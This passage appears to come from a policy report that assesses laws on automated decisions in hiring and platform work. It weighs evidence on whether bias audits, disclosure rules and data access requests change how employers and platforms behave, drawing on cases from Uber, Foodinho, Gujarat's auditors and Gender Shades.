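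Uber's income can rise even if its average share per trip stays the same, because the company took a bigger share of expensive trips. A driver who saw only the average would not notice the increase. Suppose Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%.

Of the 114 drivers with data for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 saw their hourly pay fall and 21 saw it rise. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger fall than for all drivers, but it is about 8%, while the table shows 14% for all drivers. The group's figures may not be adjusted for inflation, which would explain the discrepancy.

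The study's claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. But a model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024, almost as good as the 0.89 for one trained on 2023 trips. If dynamic pricing had made all earlier trips useless for predicting pay, the 2019 model should have failed too. Uber changed how it recorded fares in 2022, so that year's data may explain some of the 2022 model's failure.

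The drivers may not have been typical, either. The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, had chosen to join Worker Info Exchange's scheme, perhaps because they already had problems with Uber. About 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of London's private hire drivers, though a 2019 study of Uber drivers found that 52% were under 40. The researchers acknowledge that changes in demand or the number of drivers could have affected pay and waiting times, so they cannot attribute the whole fall in pay to dynamic pricing.

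The study gave drivers information that the app did not, but there is little sign that it changed how Uber set their pay. Around the start of 2025, several months before the study came out, Uber began to show drivers its average share for each week, but it still did not show its share of each trip.

TaxiPoint reports that Worker Info Exchange has used the findings to campaign for a ban on dynamic pay. Its work with drivers' data also led to a collective action, which a related foundation, WIE International, brought in the Netherlands in 2026 for Uber drivers in seven countries. The foundation wants the court to award compensation and to stop Uber from automatically setting pay and allocating trips without a legal basis.

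The foundation commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses from data obtained through access requests. Oxera's preliminary figures, which are a claimant's estimates, appear in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons. In the UK data, 66.7% of drivers lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

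### What the requesters needed

Most people who send an access request don't have this kind of support. Binns and colleagues report that getting data from platforms often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. They also say they could not have done the study without Worker Info Exchange's long campaign to recruit drivers. Even with researchers' help, the Spanish couriers and drivers got no reply to most of their requests.

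The court cases are also a selective sample of companies. A company that answers a request properly gives the requester little reason to sue, so an unusually high share of the cases involve refusals. The cases therefore can't show how often companies withhold explanations.

A judgment can still help people who never go to court. Any borrower can now cite the CJEU's rulings in a letter to a credit agency, and a data protection authority has clearer grounds to act on a borrower's complaint. This should make requests easier and more successful, but there is little evidence yet that it has. The tests of home insurers ended in 2021, before both rulings. SCHUFA's new score is the only clear example here of a company giving all its customers better explanations.

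### Italy's orders to Foodinho

A data protection authority can investigate a company's algorithms without waiting for someone to win an access dispute. Italy's authority, the Garante, did this twice with Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo.

In 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. According to JD Supra, the regulator found that the company had not adequately explained to couriers how its system managed orders and had given them no way to challenge the algorithm's decisions. PYMNTS reports that the regulator also ordered Foodinho to change the algorithms that managed its 19,000 couriers. This order went further than the explanations the Uber drivers had sought.

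Problems continued after the order. According to the decision by Garante Privacy (2024), Italy's financial police inspected the company for the Garante in December 2022 and early 2023, and investigators returned that July after receiving a report about Glovo's courier app. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for violations affecting more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that several problematic practices had continued since the first fine, such as sending couriers standard messages when blocking or deactivating their accounts.

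The larger fine came to about €143 per courier, only slightly more than the €137 in 2021. Glovo may have found it cheaper to pay than to rebuild its software, although the repeated violations could also have resulted from slow or careless work.

Some changes required by the 2024 order are easier to verify than a fairer algorithm. Foodinho had to stop using facial recognition to check couriers' identities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho*. The company asked for more time because the work was technically complex, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the Garante gave it another 90 days. It then had 120 days to delete the biometric data and 150 days to make the other changes, and had to report its actions to the authority.

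These deadlines put more pressure on Foodinho than an explanation alone would have, but they are not evidence that the company complied or that couriers' pay or job security improved. The campaign network EDRi hopes the decision will also help couriers in Germany, Spain and other countries where Glovo operates. In *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*, it invites unions there to use the Italian findings without repeating the investigation.

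## Experiments on whether audits and disclosure change behaviour

Experiments and before-and-after comparisons show that audits and disclosure can change what auditors and companies do, but usually under conditions that the four laws do not create. In Gujarat, India, changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked made them about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Experiments on job applicants have had less consistent results. Telling applicants that AI would assess them narrowed the gap between women and men in one trial and discouraged many people in another.

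### What a study of the laws themselves would need

No published study appears to have compared hiring in New York City with hiring elsewhere, before and after Local Law 144, to measure the law's effect. Estimates of how Spain's Rider Law affected couriers' employment and wages reflect its presumption that couriers are employees, not its duty to explain algorithms.

A study of New York's law could compare changes over time there with changes in another city. Suppose the impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.80 to 0.86 at New York employers and from 0.80 to 0.84 at similar employers in Boston. Something other than the law probably caused the rise in Boston, so the estimated effect of the law would be New York's additional rise of 0.02. Chicago would be a poor comparison because Illinois has its own laws on hiring software.

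To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to know which employers used which tools, and how each tool treated applicants of each sex and race, for at least a year before and after the law. Vendors hold many of these records and do not have to share them. Researchers would also need separate results for each type of job, since an overall ratio can hide bias in some jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) distinguishes the impact ratio for all of a tool's applicants from the ratio for each position, and points out that the city's guidance does not address the difference.

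Even with these data, the effect could be hard to detect. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did not start enforcing it until July 5, so employers may have reacted at different times. A vendor might also change its software for every customer, as HireVue did when it dropped facial analysis. Boston's figures would then improve along with New York's, and the comparison would show no effect even if the law had caused the change.

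The small number of published audits also makes any effect on hiring hard to detect. Suppose every employer has a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' selection rates, and an audit leads an employer to halve it. If one employer in 20 publishes an audit, roughly the rate in *Null Compliance*, and the others change nothing, the average gap falls only to 9.75 points. The city could get a clearer answer by choosing at random which employers to inspect, then comparing their hiring a year later with that of the employers it did not inspect.

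The other laws are no easier to study. Illinois has no filings to analyse, and the GDPR's right of access began to apply throughout the EU on the same day, so no member state can serve as a control.

### Who applies when AI does the assessing

Researchers have tested parts of the process separately, most often the effect of telling applicants about AI. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web design job and told applicants, at random, that either AI software or a hiring team would evaluate them. Women were less likely than men to complete the application, but the gap was 36% smaller when applicants expected AI, because more women and fewer men finished. Surveys suggested that this was partly because women expected human evaluators to be biased.

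The researchers then asked people in the technology industry to score the applications. These reviewers gave women lower scores than men when they could see the names, and similar scores when they could not. The gap disappeared when they saw the names along with the AI's scores. An employer that returns to human screening to avoid Local Law 144, as one told Consumer Reports it had, might therefore make things worse for women. This depends on the tool, although the researchers calculated that theirs would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce a less diverse pool than people did.

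*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would match them with employers. Their participation was lower than that of both people who expected a human to do the matching and people who were told nothing about it. The comparison with people told nothing is more useful here, because an employer that ignores a notice requirement usually says nothing rather than promising a human reviewer.

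Women may also react differently in different settings. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, in *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, ran an online experiment in which participants prepared applications and decided whether to submit them under four systems of evaluation: a person, a large language model, and two combinations of both. Participants applied less when the model was involved, and the drop was larger among women. This contradicts the web design trial, but these participants compared the systems side by side in a competitive setting, whereas each web design applicant heard about only one. People's opinions of AI may also have changed since that trial, which ended in February 2022. The web design trial is better evidence of how people behave when a real job is available, but it covers one job in an industry where women have particular reason to expect bias from people.

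The type of interview may matter more than who evaluates it. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs and received 3,296 applications. They asked some applicants to record answers to interview questions, offered others a live online interview, and let a control group continue without either. About 85% of the control group continued, compared with 68% of those offered a live interview and 40% of those asked to record their answers. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

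Some of these applicants expected AI to evaluate their recordings and others expected a person. In preliminary results, the researchers found no evidence that more people dropped out when they expected AI. Illinois's law covers this type of interview. If applicants object mainly to talking to a camera, few additional applicants may drop out when an employer tells them about the AI. Employers would then have little reason to change their software to keep applicants.

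If a notice deters people from applying, a bias audit will not reveal it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would apply for a job, but the notice puts off 20 of the men and 40 of the women. The software then selects half of the remaining applicants in each group, which is 40 men and 30 women. The impact ratio is 1.0 because both groups are selected at the same rate, yet women get a quarter fewer places than men. Without the notice, the same selection rate would have given men and women equal numbers of places.

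Leibbrandt and List (2025), in *Do equal employment opportunity statements encourage racial minorities?*, varied whether job adverts in ten US cities included a statement that the employer offered equal opportunities. Among more than 2,000 jobseekers, the statement did not make members of racial minorities more willing to apply. It discouraged them in some cities but not generally, so the safer conclusion is that the statements did not help. An employer that publishes a good impact ratio to reassure applicants might get the same result, though a ratio contains more information than a promise.

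None of these experiments gave applicants a bias audit to read. The trial registered as *Understanding How Information about AI affects Response to AI* comes closer. It compares a group labelled "AI-Explained" with one labelled "AI-Biased", and measures whether minority and majority applicants differ in how often they start and complete an application. Its results could indicate whether a warning about bias deters the people it is meant to protect.

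### How applicants present themselves to AI

Applicants who continue may change their answers. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected AI to assess them. Participants believed AI would reward this.

In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 for those simply describing themselves, 5.60 for those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for AI.

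The researchers also tried this with freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. They posted two adverts for an event planner that were identical except that AI would assess applicants for one and a person would assess them for the other. There were 278 applicants in total. Those in the AI group rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 in the other group, a small difference that was only just statistically significant. The platform did not allow proper random assignment, so the controlled studies are stronger evidence.

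These shifts could affect who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% of participants in one study would pass when assessed by AI but fail when assessed by a person if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6. This probably overstates the effect, because participants answered on two occasions at least four days apart, and some would have crossed the cutoff by chance even with the same assessor both times.

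The effect was weaker when participants learned that AI would do the early assessment but a person would make the final decision. It disappeared when the researchers asked participants to think of reasons their assumptions about the AI might be wrong. A notice that describes what a tool measures might therefore do less harm than one that only discloses that the employer uses AI. New York and Illinois both require the more detailed notice, but nobody in these studies received a real notice under either law. Applicants who know exactly what a tool measures can also tailor their answers to it.

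Many applicants suspect that software is involved even without a notice, so a notice changes less for them. The researchers surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment test from the company Equalture, which had not told them who would assess it. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that audits can change an organisation's behaviour comes from factories in Gujarat. Since 1996, certain polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed that many of these reports were false and tested a way to make them more accurate.

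Factories chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the readings taken by independent engineers were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

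The researchers randomly assigned about half of the trial's 473 factories to a new audit system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

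Auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories under the new system. Because the firms were the same, the difference in their reports came from the change in their incentives.

The reform also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution clearly fell, but the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good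 reason to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. These penalties included cutting off utilities, which the regulator had done to about 10% of the factories in the year before the trial. An accurate report gave a factory a reason to clean up because the regulator might act on it.

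| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's trial | New York's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The employer or vendor |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The employer or vendor |
| Independent repeat measurements | Not routine | 20% of readings | None required |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No |
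| Limit on the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty for a bad result | Fine, closure or loss of utilities | The same | None under this law |

New York's audits resemble Gujarat's old system, but that does not prove that New York's auditors falsify results. They have less need to, because employers can keep audits they dislike off their websites. Under the laws that require no audit, a works council or a person making an access request receives the organisation's own account and usually cannot check it independently.

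The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But New York could not count on the same improvement if it copied only one part, such as random assignment. If employers still negotiated the fee, auditors might have to cut corners to cover their costs.

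Better auditing also did not increase participation. About 30% of factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it, and the share was similar in both groups. Some had shut down or changed products, but Duflo and colleagues note that factories that did not submit usually claimed the rule did not apply to them. New York's law also lets employers judge whether it applies to them, and its penalties are much weaker. Random assignment of auditors and repeat checks might improve the audits that employers commission, but would do little to make more employers commission them.

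Pollution is also easier to re-measure than bias. An engineer can take another sample from the same chimney a few days later. A second auditor of hiring software would depend on the same records as the first, and would need access to the full records to catch a false calculation or a convenient choice of applicants. Neither auditor could recover the race of applicants who never stated it. Gujarat also fixed which pollutants auditors had to measure and the format of their reports, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide many details of how they access the system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

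A factory's audit describes that factory, but a New York audit that pools data from several employers might barely change when one of them improves its hiring. Reducing pollution also benefits the people nearby, while an impact ratio can rise without helping anyone.

### Naming the makers of face-analysis software

Public criticism of named products has led companies to improve them without any law. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The test used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include both sexes and a range of skin tones. The auditors sent the companies the results privately that December and published them, with the companies named, in February 2018.

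*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. It compared error rates for lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
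|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and no company achieved this by making its software worse for lighter-skinned men.

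The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence that the audit caused the improvements. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The auditors had also chosen the original companies partly for their market influence, and influential companies may respond faster to criticism. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is stronger evidence. Buolamwini led the original audit and so had an interest in showing that it worked, but the error rates do not depend on her interpretation.

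The companies could in theory have tuned their software to this test, but that is unlikely to explain much, because the auditors had not given them the photographs. Still, better results on one task do not guarantee better results on another. A later test by the US standards agency NIST covered 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

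Companies can also choose flattering measurements. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of about 17%. Without an outside test, readers would have seen only IBM's figure.

Like Gender Shades, New York's law makes results for combinations of sex and race public. But Gender Shades tested every company's product on the same photographs, so customers could see that one product was worse than another. New York's employers publish ratios for different applicants and different jobs, if they publish at all. Gender Shades also chose which companies to test, and they could not decline or withhold the results. The other three laws make even less information public.

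Hiring software would be harder to test this way. Outsiders could buy access to the face-analysis products and run the photographs through them, but they usually can't do this with an employer's screening tool. The auditors also had a label for each photograph to check the software's guess against. There is no such label for whether an applicant should have got an interview, so a company can dispute what a low impact ratio means in a way that IBM could not dispute a misclassified face. An employer with ten vacancies also cannot hire more women without hiring fewer men, a trade-off that doesn't arise with face analysis because software can classify everyone correctly.

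### Reporting pay gaps in Denmark and the United Kingdom

Laws that require employers to report the gap between men's and women's pay are a closer parallel, because they too require disclosure of a statistic about groups without setting a limit on it. These laws apply only to employers above a certain size, so economists have measured their effects by comparing changes in pay at employers just above the threshold with changes at employers just below it.

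A 2006 Danish law requires firms with at least 35 employees to produce pay statistics by sex. In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) used administrative records of workers and their employers to compare firms covered by the law with slightly smaller ones. The pay gap fell by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mainly because men's pay rose more slowly. Productivity also fell, but firms spent less on wages, so their profits did not change noticeably.

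In the United Kingdom, employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish their gender pay gaps since 2018. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2025) compared employers above and below that threshold and found that the rule closed about 19% of the gap by slowing the growth of men's pay. Employers under more public scrutiny seemed to reduce their gaps the most.

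The Danish firms gave their statistics to their employees and did not have to publish them. That is encouraging for Spain's approach, which gives the information to people inside the company who can raise it in negotiations. The British results offer some support for New York's reliance on publicity. Unlike New York, however, the UK collects every employer's figures on one government website, where journalists can rank them.

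The pay laws also give employers much less discretion to decide whether they are covered. An employer can hardly claim not to know whether it has 250 employees, and outsiders can often check. If New York had first applied its law only to employers above a certain size, researchers could have compared them with smaller employers. Violations would have been easier to spot only if every covered employer had to say whether it used such software.

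Pay is simpler to report than the effects of an algorithm. An employer already has the pay and sex of everyone on its payroll, and it sets that pay itself. But it may not know the sex or race of most applicants, and it may lease hiring software that only the vendor can change. Pay statistics also describe the outcome that matters to workers, while an impact ratio describes one stage of hiring. Even so, the pay gap in both countries narrowed mainly because men's pay rose more slowly, not because women earned much more.

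## How later laws on automated decisions differ from the first ones

Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and California have adopted newer rules on automated decisions about workers. Like New York City's law, these rules rely on notices to the people affected, but none of them requires employers to publish a bias audit. Some go further than the early laws by making discriminatory results unlawful or letting a rejected applicant ask for a human review. A new EU directive entitles platform workers and their representatives to much more information than Spain's Rider Law does.

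It is hard to show that lawmakers were responding to the early laws. Cunningham and Witt describe Connecticut's law as derived from laws such as New York's, but they are lawyers in private practice and cite no legislative record. Some of the new laws also came too early to reflect much of the evidence. Illinois, for example, adopted its amendments in August 2024, more than a year before the Comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement.

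### Audits or notices in Connecticut

In March 2026 the labour committee of Connecticut's legislature voted 9–4 for SB 435, which would have required yearly bias audits and closed many of the gaps that researchers found in New York. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 435* (2026) describes the bill's terms but does not mention New York. The law that the governor signed in May, SB 5, requires notices but no audit.

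| | New York's Local Law 144 | Connecticut's SB 435 (proposed) | Connecticut's SB 5 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent bias audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| State approval of auditors | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Where the results go | Employer's website | Employer's website and the labour commissioner | Not applicable |
| Tool with a disparate impact | Employer may keep using it | Employer must stop unless the commissioner approves a correction | Other discrimination law applies |
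| Who can enforce the duties | City | Applicants, employees, unions and the attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 435 would also have covered any software that helps make an employment decision, so an employer could not have avoided an audit by saying it gave the score little weight. Auditors would have had to check error rates and look for less discriminatory alternatives, which New York's auditors do not have to do. But the definition was broad enough to include software that searches résumés for keywords, so a small company with a basic filter would have needed an audit every year.

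SB 5 leaves more to the employer's judgement. According to Cunningham and Witt, it applies when software is a "substantial factor" in a decision, and an employer need not disclose a tool if a reasonable person would find its use obvious. They add that earlier versions of the bill included duties to tell people about their right to opt out and to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, but lawmakers dropped both. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* reports that the law also sets up a pilot for outside organisations to verify AI systems.

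The notices must begin in October 2027. They must name the product and list the types of data it analyses, which would help anyone who wanted to complain.

One part of SB 5 is already in force, and it is clearer when it applies. Since October 2026, an employer that has to notify the state of a mass layoff must also say whether AI or other technology contributed to it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Because every such employer has to answer, the state can tell a missing answer from a "no", but it still has to trust the employer's account of what caused the layoffs.

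### Colorado's replacement of an untested law

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these state laws in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess the risks of their systems. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since the governor signed it.

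The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that Colorado's act compelled speech and imposed the state's views on AI systems. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Later that month, the court suspended enforcement at the request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general because the legislature might replace the act. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but efforts to revise the act had begun long before. The original act never took effect, so its repeal doesn't show how well it would have worked.

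The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the risk assessments with notices, explanations and human review. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers employment, housing, lending and several other areas. It applies to software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. New York's law does not cover an employer that gives equal weight to a score, a résumé and an interview, but Colorado's normally would.

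An organisation can give its first notice by posting it prominently. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must describe the decision and the software's role to them within 30 days. They can then ask for the software's name and version and the sources of their data, correct factual errors, and request a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

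This timing suits applicants better than New York's, because a person who has just been turned down for a job or a loan has a reason to read the explanation. But the act does not expressly require the organisation to tell her which factors counted against her. The organisation could tell a rejected applicant that a program ranked her too low for an interview without explaining why, and she cannot use the right of correction to challenge the score itself.

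Colorado has also dealt with part of the vendor problem by requiring vendors to give customers the information they need for these notices and to disclose the product's known limitations. Organisations must keep records of their compliance for three years. But the act does not require vendors to supply results by race or sex, so a customer might still be unable to test the software for bias.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, an organisation generally has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers whole sectors of the economy, so the attorney general may have to rely on complaints, as New York City did.

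The act requires a yearly public report on the number of lawsuits and cure periods, starting in January 2028. But this requirement is in the same subsection as the 60-day cure period, which expires on January 1, 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports.

In the autumn of 2026, the attorney general had not yet settled the detailed rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the act. He objected, among other things, to a rule that would presume, in certain circumstances, that software had influenced a decision. This rule would give employers less freedom to declare themselves exempt, so it may matter more than the wording of the notices.

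The Chamber also wanted a binding grace period. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. xAI can still ask the court to block enforcement once the rules are final.

### Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects

Since January 2026, amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act have barred employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, firing, discipline and other employment decisions, even if the employer did not intend it. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. A Texas law that took effect the same day requires proof of intent to discriminate, not just a discriminatory result.

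An Illinois employer must also give notice that it uses AI, and failing to do so is itself a civil rights violation. A person can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later sue. The amendments therefore carry penalties, which the video interview law lacks, and they don't use the "solely" test that limits that law's reporting duty.

Unlike the older law, the later laws do not require employers to report results by race. An applicant who suspects that a tool favours one group may have to sue to get the figures that would prove it.

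It is also unclear what a notice must contain. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* notes that the legislature left this to the department's rules. In May 2026 the department proposed rules that would have required employers to name the product and its developer, explain the product's purpose and list the data it collects. It withdrew them in June, saying it needed time for "continued collaboration with other state agencies" (quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

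The notice duty still applies, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The department had not published a second draft of the rules by about the start of September, according to Epstein Becker Green. Until it does, an employer could tell staff only that it "uses AI" and argue that it has complied. Researchers could count the notices but would have no official standard for judging whether they comply.

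### California's rules on hiring and firing

California regulates automated decisions through several sets of rules. Since October 2025, regulations under its civil rights law have applied expressly to automated decision systems. When investigating a complaint, state agencies may consider whether the employer tested its software for bias. This gives employers a reason to test even though they do not have to publish the results. But an employer that finds a problem and ignores it may be worse off than if it had not tested, so some may still prefer not to test.

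A second set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's act. The California rules cover only businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

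That definition should exclude a manager who approves whatever the software recommends, but the business first decides for itself whether its managers qualify. An Uber driver had to go to a Dutch appeal court to show that the company's human review was only symbolic. A Californian applicant would have no easier way to find out what a reviewer did.

People the privacy rules do cover get more than people in Colorado. They can learn how the system used their data to produce its output, and the business must offer either an alternative process or an appeal to a person. The rules make an exception for software that only assesses a candidate's ability to do a job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business would need some evidence to rely on that exception, which might encourage testing, though the applicant might never see the results.

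The third change concerns current employees. On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of laws on AI at work (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). They include SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

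According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, when an employer relies mainly on software for a decision, the law requires a person to check that decision against other evidence, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The worker must also receive a written notice that describes the data and names someone who can explain further. After the legislature passed the bill, Epstein Becker Green reported that workers could sue and that each violation would carry a $500 penalty.

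SB 947 requires an employer to change how it makes a decision, which none of the four early laws does directly. Such a change can matter more than disclosure. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes a health worker who answers patients' calls and, because her voice is hoarse, has struggled with software that scores her empathy. A notice would add little, because she already knows about the software.

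### Platform workers and AI in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes much further than the Rider Law. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers, to workers' representatives and, on request, to national authorities. They must include the main parameters behind decisions and their relative importance. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review.

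Several of these provisions address problems that researchers found in Spain. The information rights extend to self-employed couriers, who cannot elect a works council. Workers' representatives can call on an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. Platforms must also involve the representatives in evaluating the effects of their systems at least every two years. These provisions help only if representatives use their rights, which they did not do under the Rider Law, but representatives would have fewer reasons not to.

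Spain was late in carrying out the directive. Garcia (2026), in *Public consultation on the transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, reports that at the end of August the government was still consulting the public on what its bill should contain. It planned to extend delivery couriers' protection to platform workers generally, strengthen human oversight, and take account of a new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work. The bill is a rare case in which lawmakers are working directly from one of the early laws, and they intend to extend it.

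The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. This category includes most hiring software. A person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a human took part in the decision, unlike the GDPR's duty to explain the logic.

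Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a company that decides its product is exempt from the high-risk category must record its reasons and register the product in a public database. Outsiders could check that database entry, whereas in New York an employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, until as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring software.

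The Commission also proposed narrowing the GDPR's right of access. An organisation could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission was concerned about people who make requests only to provoke a refusal and claim compensation, which does happen. But the wording could also cover an employee who wants records for a dismissal dispute, or drivers who pool their data to study their pay. At present an organisation cannot refuse either request merely because of the person's motive.

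The table compares the newer laws on the points that limited the early ones. Under each newer law, the organisation still makes the first judgement about whether it is covered.

| Law | What brings a decision under it | Who receives the information | Can a discriminatory result be unlawful? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | The person affected | Yes, under existing discrimination law | Attorney general; individuals for discrimination only |
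| Illinois's amendments | Employer uses AI in a covered employment decision | Employees and, on some lawyers' reading, applicants | Yes, under the amendments themselves | State agency and individuals |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Software is a substantial factor | Applicants and employees | Yes, under existing discrimination law | Attorney general; individuals for discrimination only |
| California's privacy rules | Software decides without real human involvement | The person affected | Yes, under separate civil rights rules | State authorities |
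| California's SB 947 | Employer relies mainly on software to fire or discipline | The worker affected | Yes, under separate civil rights rules | State and workers |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make or support decisions | Workers, representatives and authorities | Yes, under existing equality law | Authorities, workers and their representatives |

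### Mobley v. Workday

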